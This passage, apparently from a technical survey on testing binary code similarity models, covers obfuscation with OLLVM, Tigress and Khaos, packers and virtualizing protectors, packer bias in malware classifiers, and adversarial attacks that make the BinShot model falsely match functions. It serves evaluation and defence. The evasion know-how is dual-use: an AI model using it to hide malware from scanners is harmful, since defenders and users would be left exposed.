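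The team then replaced queries from its own builds with queries from representative binaries in real devices. This raised the MRR from 0.818 to 0.981, where 1 is a perfect score, without a new model. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues searched only the library that contained the flaw instead of the entire firmware, which improved the MRR by 18.5%. That gain depends on first identifying the correct library.

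Both results are probably optimistic because of how Guo and colleagues labelled true matches. They needed function names to confirm a match, but 97% of the binaries were stripped. A stripped library still keeps the names of functions that other programs call, so the team could label those, but not internal helpers, which inlining can remove entirely (section 4). The labels also relied on version strings, so a function that a vendor had repaired without updating the version would still count as vulnerable. The team compiled its queries only for ARM, and the two MRR figures do not separate the effect of the processor from that of the compiler.

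### Identifying the target's compiler

To build a matching query, an analyst must first find out how the vendor built the target. Tools such as `readelf` print the processor, word size and byte order from the file header. Many files also contain a compiler version string that ordinary stripping leaves in place.

GCC's support library can provide more information. In a guide, the security company Trellix searches this library on an old device for the text "gcc" and finds a path left over from the build machine. From that path alone, Trellix identifies an ARMv5 processor, GCC 4.3.3, the C library uClibc and the calling convention. However, the path only describes how the support library was built, and the vendor may have obtained other programs on the device already compiled.

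Statically linked programs contain their own copies of library functions, so there is no separate library file to inspect. *stelftools* (Akabane, Okamoto and Kawayoya) identifies the toolchain (the compiler and its libraries) from those copies. It has patterns for more than 700 toolchains and covers 17 instruction sets. On 150 malware samples from small networked devices, it identified 25,409 of 26,128 library functions.

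A binary rarely contains a readable record of its optimization level. An analyst can estimate the level by taking a library known to be in the target, compiling it at O2, O3 and Os, and checking which build best matches the target functions that still have names. Compilers for newer languages can make the toolchain harder to identify. Rust's main compiler, for example, generates code through LLVM, as Clang does, so instruction patterns like Clang's do not prove that the source was C.

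### When to change the query instead of the model

Changing the query takes much less computing time than retraining the model. Compiling each of Shi's 54 functions for two processors, with two compilers and at two optimization levels, would produce 432 queries, which HermesSim would embed in about 12 seconds at the speed Fan and colleagues measured. A retrained model would have to embed the whole firmware pool again, which adds the 29 hours calculated in section 2 to the training time.

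The main drawback of compiling more variants is the time it takes the analyst. Old source code often fails to compile with current tools, and Guo and colleagues sometimes had to use older system images and install dependencies by hand. Extra variants can also add false alarms. If the analyst keeps each candidate's highest score over eight queries, wrong candidates also get eight chances to score well. It is therefore better to use a few builds close to the target than every possible combination.

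This approach requires source code, or at least a copy of the function from a similar device. It doesn't help an analyst who has only one compiled malware sample and wants to find related samples for other processors. In that case the model has to handle the differences between processors, for instance by taking lifted code as input, as *VexIR2Vec* (2025) does for x86 and ARM (section 10).

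## Testing on obfuscated code

Most studies of obfuscated code test models on three transformations: control-flow flattening, bogus control flow and instruction substitution. All three come from OLLVM (Obfuscator-LLVM), an obfuscating version of the Clang compiler. Each alters a different property of the code, so a tester who knows a model's input can often predict which transformation will reduce its performance most.

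### Flattening a three-block function

This C function returns the size of a number without its sign:

```c
int magnitude(int x) {
    if (x < 0)       /* block A */
        x = -x;      /* block B */
    return x;        /* block C */
}
```

Its control-flow graph has three blocks and three edges. A leads either to B or straight to C, and B leads to C. Flattening removes these links. It gives each block a number, keeps the number of the next block in a variable, and puts all the blocks into a `switch` statement inside a loop:

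```c
int magnitude(int x) {
    int next = 0;                                /* entry */
    for (;;) {
        switch (next) {                          /* dispatcher */
        case 0: next = (x < 0) ? 1 : 2; break;   /* A */
        case 1: x = -x; next = 2; break;         /* B */
        case 2: return x;                        /* C */
        }
    }
}
```

The new graph has five blocks and six edges, provided the compiler adds no default branch and compiles the choice in A without a jump. The entry leads to the dispatcher, the dispatcher leads to A, B and C, and A and B lead back to the dispatcher. The triangle has become a star, with no edges between A, B and C. Their order now depends only on the values of `next`, which an obfuscator can encrypt. Larger functions become stars with more points, so unrelated functions end up with similar graphs.

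For an input of −5, the processor now executes seven blocks instead of three. In *BinCodex*, Zhang and colleagues found that flattening made programs 2.8 times slower, which they consider too slow for most real software.

### Bogus branches and rewritten arithmetic

Bogus control flow adds branches that the program never takes. Each branch depends on an opaque predicate, a condition that always has the same result but is hard for a tool to evaluate. One example is *x*² ≠ −1. For 32-bit integers, this holds even if the multiplication overflows, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, while the bit pattern for −1 leaves 3.

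To disguise block B, OLLVM copies it, adds junk instructions to the copy, and inserts a test that always selects the original. If the copy leads back to B, the graph has five blocks and six edges, as it does after flattening, but here the original edges from A to C and from B to C remain.

Instruction substitution leaves the graph alone and rewrites the arithmetic inside the blocks. For example, *a* + *b* may become *a* − (−*b*), or *a* + *r* + *b* − *r* with a random constant *r*. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions go further by combining arithmetic with bitwise logic:

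*a* + *b* = (*a* XOR *b*) + 2(*a* AND *b*).

XOR adds each pair of bits without carrying, AND marks the positions that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left. For 5 and 3, this gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8.

Uhm, Kwon and Koo (2025), in *On the Learnability, Robustness, and Adaptability of Deep Learning Models*, classify OLLVM's substitutions and a similar feature of Tigress, another obfuscator, as simple forms of this technique. OLLVM chooses at random among four replacements for addition and three for subtraction. It often inserts random constants, whereas Tigress relies more on logical operators.

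### Source, intermediate code or finished binary

Tigress rewrites C source code before compilation. OLLVM works on the compiler's intermediate representation, as does Hikari, a modified version of OLLVM that is no longer maintained. Hikari can split blocks and replace direct jumps with jumps through a register. Tools such as VMProtect and Themida change the finished binary.

The stage at which code is obfuscated matters because the compiler continues to optimize after Tigress or OLLVM has transformed the code. When building BinCodex, Zhang and colleagues found that the compiler usually turned OLLVM's substituted instructions back into the originals. To prevent this, they split blocks and inserted instructions that do nothing. They also compiled at O2, partly because O3 can remove OLLVM's effects. A model may therefore score high on substituted code only because the compiler undid the substitution.

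Each approach also leaves some code out of the test. OLLVM replaces the ordinary compiler and needs few changes to a build, but its flattening and bogus control flow skip functions that involve exceptions. Tigress accepts one C file at a time, so Uhm, Kwon and Koo had to merge the source files of each Coreutils program. They also had to patch an error in how Tigress handled a macro, and some programs still failed to compile. Tools that rewrite binaries need no source code, but they depend on disassembly and can make the errors described in section 1.

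### Predicting the damage

| Transformation | What it changes | Models it should affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | almost every edge | models that use the control-flow graph |
| Bogus control flow | adds blocks and edges, keeps many old ones | the same models, but less severely |
| Instruction substitution | instructions inside blocks | models that use instruction sequences |
| Block reordering | the order of blocks in the file | models that take instructions in file order |

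Gemini's update rule from section 5, which sums the vectors of a block's neighbours, explains the first prediction. In the original `magnitude`, C receives information from A and B. After flattening, its only neighbour is the dispatcher. Later rounds still pass information from A and B to C, but only after it has been summed at the dispatcher, so the order of the blocks is lost.

Transformations that lengthen a function can also push some of its original code past a model's length limit.

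### OLLVM against three kinds of model

Uhm and colleagues ran the broadest test of these predictions. They compiled 12 software packages into 620 binaries, using Clang at optimization levels O0 to O3 for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. Their system, ASMFooler, applied eight transformations to produce 9,565 variants. Of these, 2,310 came from a version of OLLVM that the team had updated for a recent compiler.

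The six models are the graph networks Gemini and Genius (Gemini's predecessor), the instruction-embedding models Asm2Vec and SAFE, and the transformers Trex and BinShot. The table gives recall, the share of true pairs that a model accepted, for three of them:

| OLLVM transformation | Genius | Gemini | Asm2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.788 |
| Instruction substitution | 0.950 | 0.904 | 0.782 |
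| Bogus control flow | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.675 |
| Flattening | 0.279 | 0.294 | 0.595 |
| All three | 0.272 | 0.183 | 0.393 |

The graph models behaved as predicted. Flattening reduced recall by 0.673 for Genius and 0.611 for Gemini, bogus control flow reduced it by about half as much, and substitution had almost no effect. *Obfuscation-Resilient Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Dominance Enhanced Semantic Graph* (2025) also attributes the weakness of graph-based models to unstable control flow. It presents ORCAS, a model that represents relations between instructions and blocks without the control-flow structure.

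Genius's precision also fell under flattening, from 0.825 to 0.522, mainly because it identified fewer true pairs. Its false positives rose only from about 200 to 255 per 1,000 true pairs in the test.

The prediction is wrong for substitution, since Asm2Vec lost only 0.006. The compiler may have reversed some of the substitutions, and most functions may contain too little arithmetic for substitution to matter.

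The effect of combined transformations differs from the sum of their separate effects. Asm2Vec's losses from the three transformations applied separately total 0.312, but it lost 0.395 when they were combined. Genius lost hardly more from the combination than from flattening alone, because flattening left little of the original graph to damage.

BinShot, which does not use the control-flow graph, withstood OLLVM fairly well, but combining all three transformations significantly reduced the performance of all six models.

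### Rewriting and reordering finished code

The team also used transformations that add little or no code. In-place rewriting swaps equivalent instructions, reorders instructions within a block, reassigns registers and changes the order in which a function saves and restores them. Block reordering moves whole blocks to new positions and adjusts the jumps. The table gives recall before and after each change:

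| Model | In-place rewriting | Block reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Genius | 0.943 → 0.564 | 0.952 → 0.907 |
| Gemini | 0.886 → 0.554 | 0.905 → 0.857 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.819 → 0.733 | 0.698 → 0.687 |
| SAFE | 0.782 → 0.509 | 0.762 → 0.695 |
| Trex | 0.905 → 0.831 | 0.897 → 0.861 |
| BinShot | 0.953 → 0.271 | 0.972 → 0.036 |

BinShot missed more than 96% of true pairs after block reordering, although reordering leaves the control-flow graph intact. Uhm and colleagues attribute this to BinShot's lack of control-flow information. Asm2Vec uses random walks and Trex uses execution traces, so both depend less on a block's position in the file.

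This explanation is incomplete, because flattening also disturbs the order of the code, and BinShot still performed adequately on flattened code. The team ran the other five models through a shared benchmark tool but preprocessed BinShot's input separately, which may have contributed to the sharp drop in its performance.

The losses of Genius and Gemini under in-place rewriting are also surprising, because the rewriting should preserve the control-flow graph and change few of the attributes these models count. OLLVM's substitution, a similar kind of change, barely affected them. A tester who sees such a result should compare the control-flow graphs that the disassembler recovers before and after rewriting. If they differ, part of the loss comes from the disassembler.

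**Added instructions.** The remaining variants have up to 100 bytes of extra code at the start of each function. Half use semantic NOPs, which are instruction sequences that run but have no net effect, such as saving a register, adding a number to it and restoring it. The other half use junk code that never runs because a jump skips it.

Semantic NOPs sharply reduced the recall of Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot but hardly affected the graph models Genius and Gemini, since the NOPs change only the contents of the first block. Junk code had some effect on the graph models because the jump over it adds a block. It affected Asm2Vec the least, probably because Asm2Vec's random walks follow the jump and never enter the junk. Bogus control flow is harder for Asm2Vec to avoid, since its walks can follow either branch of an opaque predicate, including the one that never executes.

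### Making unrelated functions match

All these changes cause missed matches. Uhm and colleagues also tried to cause false positives by making BinShot match an unrelated function to a chosen target. Their algorithm first inserts a jump at the start of the unrelated function, which skips any instructions added after it. It then draws 20 candidate instructions at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in the target, and adds the one that raises the similarity score most. It repeats this step until the score passes a threshold or the function reaches a size limit.

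The team tested the attack on ten targets and 10,366 unrelated functions. With at most 20 inserted instructions, it succeeded for 61% to 98% of functions, depending on the target. With at most 100, it succeeded for at least 98.9%. Successful attacks needed an average of 14.75 instructions. However, the algorithm needs a numerical score after every trial, so it would not work directly in the scenario the team describes, where the service returns only yes or no.

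The same altered functions fooled other models less often. Averaged over the ten targets, Trex rejected 86% of the false pairs, Asm2Vec 90%, and the other three at least 96%. The team considers the attack's transfer to Trex strong, but gives no error rates for the same pairs without the inserted code, so Trex might have accepted some of the remaining 14% anyway.

### Why Asm2Vec's scores disagree

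Asm2Vec's developers originally reported that it withstood OLLVM's obfuscation well. They compiled four libraries with and without obfuscation and searched for each function from one version in the other. The next table compares the Recall@1 they reported with the share of its original recall that Asm2Vec kept in Uhm and colleagues' test.

| OLLVM transformation | Original Recall@1 | Share of recall kept in the later test |
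|---|---|---|
| Instruction substitution | 0.961 | 99% |
| Bogus control flow | 0.885 | 86% |
| Flattening | 0.844 | 76% |
| All three | 0.814 | 50% |

The two tests gave roughly similar results for single transformations but not for the combination. Asm2Vec did far worse still on the mixed obfuscated set of Fan and colleagues (section 2), with a Recall@1 of 0.16.

The disagreement is partly due to the metric, because obfuscation can reduce recall at a fixed threshold without affecting search results. Suppose it lowers the score of a true pair from 0.9 to 0.45, while every wrong candidate stays below 0.4. The true match still ranks first, so Recall@1 doesn't change, but a model with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the pair.

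The two evaluations also trained Asm2Vec on different data. Its developers trained it on the same binary they then searched, which was possible because it needs no labelled pairs, so every candidate function was in the training data. Fan and colleagues trained it on other projects. The original evaluation also searched one library at a time, and the largest had just over 5,000 functions.

The version of OLLVM may matter too. Zhang and colleagues warn that the old versions used in earlier studies lose their effect at high optimization levels. This cannot explain everything, because in the original test, substitution still altered 99% of functions and flattening increased the number of blocks and edges by an average of 376%.

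### Moving code between functions

OLLVM's transformations stay within a single function. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Khaos* that this is why similarity tools can now handle them. Their obfuscator, also called Khaos, moves code between functions through fission and fusion. Fission moves a group of blocks from a function into a new function that the original calls, which is the reverse of inlining. Fusion merges two functions into one and adds a parameter that selects which body to run. If `bar` and `foo` merge, calls to `bar` pass a 1 and calls to `foo` pass a 0. Khaos can also combine harmless blocks from both bodies, so that a tool cannot easily separate the two.

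To limit the slowdown, fission scores each region by dividing its number of blocks by how often the program is likely to enter it, and moves the highest-scoring regions first. A six-block region that runs once scores 6, and the same region in a loop that runs 100 times scores 0.06. Compared with an O2 baseline, Khaos slowed programs by less than 7% on average, while builds from the flag-tuning tool BinTuner (section 3) ran about 30% slower.

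After fission, a function no longer has a single correct match, so Zhang and colleagues counted any of its pieces as correct. After fusion, they counted either of the two original functions. Even under this lenient rule, Khaos reduced the accuracy of five tools, including Asm2Vec and SAFE, to less than 19%. The team then searched for 14 vulnerable functions in obfuscated programs. When Khaos used fission and fusion together at full strength, more than 80% of these functions were missing from Asm2Vec's first 50 results.

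The BinCodex benchmark includes 69 published vulnerabilities and the obfuscator Khaos, which moves code between functions. When the only transformation was fission, which splits functions apart, Asm2Vec placed about half of the vulnerable functions in its first 50 results. Across the benchmark's eight tools, substitution was the easiest transformation to match, and most tools did worse when code moved between functions than on substitution or bogus control flow. A model tested only on OLLVM may therefore fail against an obfuscator like Khaos, which slows programs far less than flattening does.

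### Why results may not carry over

Two obfuscators can implement the same idea differently. OLLVM's flattening uses a `switch`, while Tigress can also use indirect jumps or function calls. OLLVM fills its unreachable blocks with altered copies of real code, while Tigress may insert random bytes or calls to functions that don't exist.

Uhm, Kwon and Koo measured how much such differences matter by training one version of BinShot on OLLVM code and another on Tigress code. Each test pair consisted of an obfuscated and an ordinary function. The table gives F1 scores:

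| Training tool | Flattening, same tool | Flattening, other tool | Arithmetic, same tool | Arithmetic, other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLLVM | 0.927 | 0.349 | 0.958 | 0.304 |
| Tigress | 0.871 | 0.492 | 0.854 | 0.593 |

The version trained on OLLVM rarely labeled a false pair from Tigress as a match, but it missed about four fifths of the true pairs. An analyst would have no warning of the missed pairs, because nearly all the matches it returned would be correct.

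The obfuscator may not account for all of the drop. The team compiled the OLLVM programs with Clang and the Tigress programs with GCC, and all the Tigress programs came from Coreutils. For ordinary code, they tested each version of the model only on programs built with its own compiler. Testing the OLLVM version on ordinary GCC code would have shown how much of the drop came from the change of compiler.

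### Building the test

A useful selection of obfuscators includes OLLVM, Tigress or another tool that works at a different stage, and Khaos or another tool that moves code between functions. At least one of them should be absent from the model's training data, for the reason given in section 2. Both sides of a pair should come from the same compiler, version and optimization level. Pairs without obfuscation serve as a control.

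Testers should also vary the strength of the obfuscation. The Khaos paper applied flattening at a ratio of only 10% in its tests of running time and matching accuracy because of the overhead, but used 100% when searching for vulnerable functions. Full strength is a stress test, while a lower setting is closer to what a vendor might accept for a whole program. Testers should report each transformation alone and then in combination. It is also worth building each program several times, since obfuscators make random choices. The study by Uhm, Kwon and Koo used default strengths and built each binary once, so its results do not show how much scores vary between builds.

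Before scoring a model, the tester should check that the obfuscator changed each function. The tester should put functions that the obfuscator skipped, or that the compiler restored, in a separate group, because they raise the score without testing the model on obfuscated code.

The obfuscated program must also still behave like the original. If a transformation breaks a function, a model that scores the pair as dissimilar is right, but the evaluation counts this as an error. Running the program's own test suite on both versions is a practical check, although it covers only the code that the tests reach. A stronger check for small rewrites is an SMT solver, a program that proves or refutes logical formulas, which can often prove that two arithmetic expressions agree for every 32-bit input.

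Uhm and colleagues tested all the in-place transformations on sample code but did not formally verify them, so they do not guarantee that every variant is correct. In-place rewriting exceeded their two-hour limit on 23 of the 620 binaries, 14 of which were builds of the PuTTY programs. Failures concentrated in a few programs can bias a test, so a report should list them by program. Uhm and colleagues have published their datasets, trained models and evaluation scripts, so a tester can check a new setup against known results before adding other obfuscators.

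## Handling packed and virtualized programs

Obfuscators such as OLLVM leave a function's machine code in the file, where a disassembler can find it. Packers compress or encrypt a program and restore it only when it runs. Virtualization-based protectors, such as VMProtect, translate selected functions into a custom instruction set and add an interpreter that executes them. Some products, including Themida, do both. A model that analyzes such a file without running it gets mostly the protector's code as input, rather than the program's.

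### How a packed program starts

A packed file contains the original program as a block of compressed or encrypted data, along with an unpacking routine. When a user starts it, the following happens:

1. The operating system loads the file and jumps to its entry point, which now belongs to the unpacking routine.
2. The routine decodes the data and writes the original instructions into memory.
3. It finds the library functions that the program needs, because the packed file usually lists only a few of them.
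4. It jumps to the program's original first instruction, and the program runs normally.

*When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti et al., 2020) lists six types of packer in order of complexity. The simplest, such as the popular UPX, unpack the whole program in one pass. Others use several layers or mix unpacking code with the program's own code. The most complex packers unpack one fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction, so the whole program is never in memory at once.

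### How a protector virtualizes a function

Take two unrelated functions:

```c
int price(int x)  { return x * 3 + 20; }
int is_hot(int x) { return x > 30; }
```

A protector translates each into bytecode, a list of numbers that only its own interpreter can execute. A toy interpreter needs six instructions:

```c
int run(const unsigned char *code, int x) {
    int s[8], n = 0;                              /* virtual stack */
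    for (;;) {
        switch (*code++) {                        /* fetch and dispatch */
        case 0: s[n++] = x; break;                /* push argument */
        case 1: s[n++] = *code++; break;          /* push constant */
        case 2: n--; s[n-1] += s[n]; break;       /* add */
        case 3: n--; s[n-1] *= s[n]; break;       /* multiply */
        case 4: n--; s[n-1] = s[n-1] > s[n]; break;  /* compare */
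        case 5: return s[n-1];
        }
    }
}
```

The bytecode for `price` is `0 1 3 3 1 20 2 5`, which means push *x*, push 3, multiply, push 20, add, return. The bytecode for `is_hot` is `0 1 30 4 5`. Each protected function is now a single call to `run` with the address of its bytecode.

The machine code of the two functions differs only in that address, which many models replace with a placeholder. Such a model receives the same input twice, so it gives the pair a cosine similarity of 1 and falsely matches them. Adding the code of `run` to both functions doesn't help, because that code is the same for both. The model also misses the match between the protected `price` and the original, which just multiplies and adds, because their code has little in common.

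Commercial interpreters are far larger. In VMProtect, each handler (the code for one virtual instruction) reads values from a virtual stack or virtual registers, performs its operation and writes the result back. In the advanced edition, each handler also computes the address of the next, a design called threaded dispatch, so there is no central loop like the one in `run`. In *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis*, Kim, Lee and Cho (2026) detected 83 handlers in the execution of a protected program that only computed *x* + *y*.

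### Recognizing a packed file

An analyst should first check whether a file is packed, then recover its code, and only then apply the model. The most common check is entropy, which measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*. A file that uses four values equally often has an entropy of 2 bits per byte. One that uses all 256 equally often has the maximum of 8. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8, and many tools treat 7.0 or more as a sign of packing. Entropy ignores the order of the bytes, however, and some packers encode their data in ways that keep it low. Images and other compressed resources can also raise the entropy of an ordinary program.

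Other checks look for an unusually short list of imported functions or for byte patterns typical of known packers. If a pattern identifies the packer, the analyst may be able to use an unpacking tool made for it.

*Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025) compares several detectors with its own transformer, Pack-ALM. Pack-ALM disassembles the whole file, including the data, and learns to distinguish real instructions from the nonsense instructions that packed data produces when disassembled.

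| Detector | Unpacked programs wrongly flagged | Standard packed programs found | Low-entropy packed malware found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of 7.0 or more | 17.26% | 76.35% | 0.03% |
| Detect It Easy (signatures) | 0% | 87.63% | 0.96% |
| PackGenome (signatures) | 0% | 68.96% | 3.51% |
| Pack-ALM with a nearest-neighbour classifier | 0.30% | 99.05% | 95.32% |

The last column is weak evidence of how often entropy fails in practice, because the samples came from a collection of low-entropy malware. Pack-ALM's training data also included low-entropy packing techniques, although the test packers and programs were kept separate from the training data. A false alarm at this stage wastes computing time, but a missed packer is worse because the model then analyses the wrong code.

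### Recovering the code

To recover packed code, an analyst usually runs the program in an isolated environment or an emulator and watches for instructions that execute from memory the program has just written. A snapshot of memory at that point may contain the original code.

Aghakhani and colleagues name four assumptions behind general-purpose unpackers: that all the original code is in memory at some point, that it appears in the last layer, that unpacking finishes before the original code runs, and that everything happens in one process. Complex packers violate these assumptions. Some also stop when they detect a debugger.

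A snapshot taken too late can also miss the code. *TraceLift* (2026) describes a three-layer test program in which code overwrites itself while running and then fills its location with zeros, so a later snapshot contains only zeros there. A disassembler for 64-bit Intel code decodes these zeros as a series of valid `add [rax], al` instructions, and a similarity model will compute an embedding for them without reporting an error.

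Failures in recognition and recovery should leave different traces in a similarity model's results:

| What went wrong | What to expect in the results |
|---|---|
| The analyst did not notice the packing | Very few functions, and strong matches between unrelated files from the same packer |
| The program stopped before unpacking | The same, even though the file has been through the unpacker |
| The snapshot came too late | Erased functions that match each other almost perfectly |
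| The program unpacked only part of its code | Good matches for some functions and no counterpart for others |
| The recovered code is still virtualized | High scores between unrelated protected functions and low scores against the originals |

Partial unpacking is the hardest of these failures to notice, because most of the results look normal. Comparing the number and total size of recovered functions across several runs can reveal it. Even after complete unpacking, the analyst should exclude the unpacking routine from the search, since it can match routines in other packed files. Calls to imported functions may also appear as bare addresses until a tool restores the function names.

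### Do malware classifiers learn malice or the packer?

Static malware classifiers often take their features directly from a packed file without unpacking it. To examine what such classifiers learn, Aghakhani and colleagues collected 50,724 Windows programs: 4,396 unpacked and harmless, 12,647 packed and harmless, and 33,681 packed and malicious. They packed this collection with nine real packers to create a second, controlled dataset. Their main classifier was a random forest with 56,543 features, including file headers, imported functions, strings and short byte sequences.

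When trained on unpacked harmless files and packed malware, the classifier wrongly flagged 2.64% of unpacked harmless files and 23.40% of packed ones. At a company with 10,000 legitimate programs, half of them packed, those rates would produce about 1,302 false alarms, 132 on the unpacked programs and 1,170 on the packed ones. An estimate based on a test without packed files would have been only 264.

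In another experiment, the harmless training files were packed with one group of packers and the malware with another. Swapping the groups for testing reduced accuracy to between 0.01% and 12.57%, because the classifier had learned to recognize the packers.

Balancing the packers reduced false alarms in the controlled dataset, where the rate on packed files fell from 99.76% to 16.03% as the share of packed files among the harmless training programs rose from zero to 100%. Packers evidently leave some useful information in place, but it does not necessarily concern the program's behaviour. One of the best clues was an archive-format header that packers tend to preserve and that was more common in harmless files.

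Such clues depend on the packer. When the team withheld one packer from training, the false-alarm rate on files packed with it was between 5% and 18% for six of the nine packers, but 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. A classifier trained on the controlled dataset missed about 42% of the packed malware from the original collection.

**Commercial products.** In February 2019, the team submitted packed files to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. Six engines that used machine learning on static features flagged between 67% and 92% of harmless packed files, depending on the engine and packer. For programs packed with PELock, one engine flagged 81.5% of the harmless files and 81.7% of the malicious ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. These rates are too old to describe current products, but a new classifier trained on datasets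 labelled with such verdicts can inherit the same errors.

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification*, a 2023 study of malware from a commercial feed, did not find the strong link between packing and misclassification that one might expect with static features. This result differs from the previous finding but is compatible with it, because a classifier can be accurate on packers like those in its training data and still fail on others.

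Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, reused the 2020 collection to see which features classifiers use. They varied the share of packed files among the harmless programs from 0% to 100%, trained neural networks with more than 90% accuracy, and approximated each network with a small decision tree. By their count, 85% to 90% of the top features were unrelated to malicious behaviour.

When all the harmless files were unpacked, the leading feature was usually the text `QQSV`. These letters are the byte values of four common instructions that save registers, and they appeared in 3,018 of 4,396 harmless files. Packing hid the sequence in most of the malware. When every file was packed, fragments of digital certificates became the leading features, because harmless programs were more often signed. A second type of classifier relied on similar features.

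The decision trees only approximate the networks, so the percentages may not describe the networks exactly. But the change in features suggests that balancing the packers does not force a classifier to learn behaviour, because it can switch to another difference between malicious and harmless files, such as signatures. A tester should report false alarms separately for packed and unpacked harmless files, hold out at least one packer, and check whether packing a harmless program changes its verdict.

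### Automated analysis of virtualized code

Tools for virtualized code address different parts of the problem, and their success rates are measured in different units. *VMHunt* (2018) finds where virtualized code begins and ends by looking for where the program switches between its own registers and the interpreter's. It then removes instructions that do not affect the result. *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026) locates the main parts of a Tigress interpreter without running it, but the analyst must still work out what the bytecode does.

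Kim, Lee and Cho's tool, VMPredator, recovers a virtualized program's computation from a recording of a single execution. It finds each place where the program stores a result in the virtual stack or registers, then traces back to the preceding indirect jump to isolate the handler. Symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols such as *x* instead of numbers, turns each handler into a formula. The tool combines the formulas, and a solver checks whether the result is equivalent to the original program.

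VMPredator fully recovered 1,048 of 1,051 programs (99.7%) protected with VMProtect 3.5.1 Ultimate. Each program had 20 original instructions, and the average time was 194 seconds. The other three failed when complex formulas exceeded a depth limit and the tool replaced parts of them with constants. This is a strong result for very small programs, but VMPredator does not yet recover branches, so its formulas describe only the path that the program took. The output for a 20-instruction program was still about 2,500 lines long, compared with 15,000 in the recording.

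Salwan's *VMProtect devirtualization* likewise combines recordings with symbolic execution and limits the method to small functions. An earlier version defeated Tigress's virtualization in 2016. Kim, Lee and Cho protected six samples with threaded dispatch. Salwan's tool solved four of them and ran out of time on the other two, while VMPredator solved all six.

**Language models.** Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASIF*, tested whether language models can explain individual virtual instructions. They also trained smaller models on code obfuscated with OLLVM, so the virtual instructions in the test were new to them. The table gives the share of each protector's instructions that a model explained correctly:

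| Protector | Instructions in the set | Best general model | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Same model with OASIF training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Virtualizer | 138 | 75.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43.5% | 59.4% |
| Themida 3.0.7 | 138 | 41.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| VMProtect 3.5 | 237 | 77.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 32.9% | 49.8% |

Newer models may do better, but these percentages apply to individual virtual instructions, not whole functions. If a function uses ten different virtual instructions and a model explains each with an independent probability of 0.772, the probability that it explains all ten is 0.772¹⁰ ≈ 0.08. Errors are probably not independent, and common instructions may be easier, but one misunderstood instruction can change the meaning of a function. Neither this test nor VMPredator's measures how many functions a tool can recover from a complete commercial program.

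Similarity models can also work on the bytecode itself. In *ShieldedCode*, Mo, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on source functions and their virtualized versions. Its Recall@1 was 0.488, compared with 0.333 for jTrans, in a test that combined unoptimized code with the second of four protection levels. However, a dedicated disassembler had already translated the bytecode into readable virtual instructions. An analyst without one would first have to build it, which is often the hardest part of the work.

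### What static analysis cannot do and what only costs time

No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will unpack code. One can take any program *P* that never unpacks code and add a routine that unpacks code after *P* finishes. The combined program unpacks code exactly when *P* finishes, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This result does not prevent an analyst from identifying a particular packer, such as UPX.

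Static analysis also fails when the file lacks necessary information. For instance, if a program downloads its decryption key from a server and the encryption is sound, nobody can recover the code from the file alone.

Most protected programs contain everything needed to run them. Aghakhani and colleagues built a test packer that encrypts the whole program with AES, a standard cipher. After they removed the clues given by file size and entropy and selected new features on a balanced dataset, their classifier was 50% accurate, no better than chance. But the packer stores the key in the file, so an analyst who finds it can decrypt the program without running it. The experiment therefore shows a limit of those features, not of static analysis in general.

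The same is true of virtualization when the file contains both the interpreter and the bytecode. Anyone who works out the six cases of `run` can read `price` and `is_hot` directly. An automated static tool can do this if it tracks the current position in both the bytecode and the interpreter. Otherwise, it mixes up values from unrelated virtual instructions. For a commercial protector, an analyst has to work out hundreds of disguised handlers and may have to start again when the instruction set changes. Running the program avoids some of this work but covers only the paths that the chosen inputs reach.

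When recovering a function's code would take too much effort, "not analysed" is a safer output than a low similarity score, as with BinXray in section 4. Testers should count unrecovered functions separately and state what share of the program the model examined.

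## Testing against binaries crafted to mislead the model

An adversary, unlike a compiler or an obfuscator, changes a program to mislead a particular model. To test for this, the tester has to search for the version of a working program that the model handles worst. The result depends heavily on what the tester allows the search to do.

### Fixing the threat model

A threat model specifies what the adversary knows, what queries it can make, what it may change and what it wants. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box adversary has the model, including its weights. A gray-box adversary knows part of the model, such as which features it extracts. A black-box adversary knows only what task the model performs. An open-source model is a white box to everyone, while a commercial cloud scanner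 is normally a black box.

Some black-box adversaries can submit altered programs and see the result, while others can't query the model at all. A numerical score helps an adversary far more than a yes-or-no answer.

The altered program must still work, and the tester should limit how many instructions or bytes the search may add. It also matters whether the adversary has the source code, because changing code before the final assembly step is much safer than rewriting a finished binary, where moving instructions can break addresses.

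**Aim.** An untargeted attack hides a match, for example by making a vulnerable function look different from every known copy. A targeted attack makes a function resemble a specific other function, for example by making a malware function look like a harmless library function. The false matches that Uhm and colleagues induced (section 6) came from targeted attacks.

The tester must also decide whether to alter the query function or one of the candidates it is compared against. Altering the query changes its score against every candidate. Altering a candidate, such as a function in firmware that an analyst is searching for a known flaw, changes only that candidate's score. Success rates measured in one setup may not apply to the other.

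### Measuring attack success

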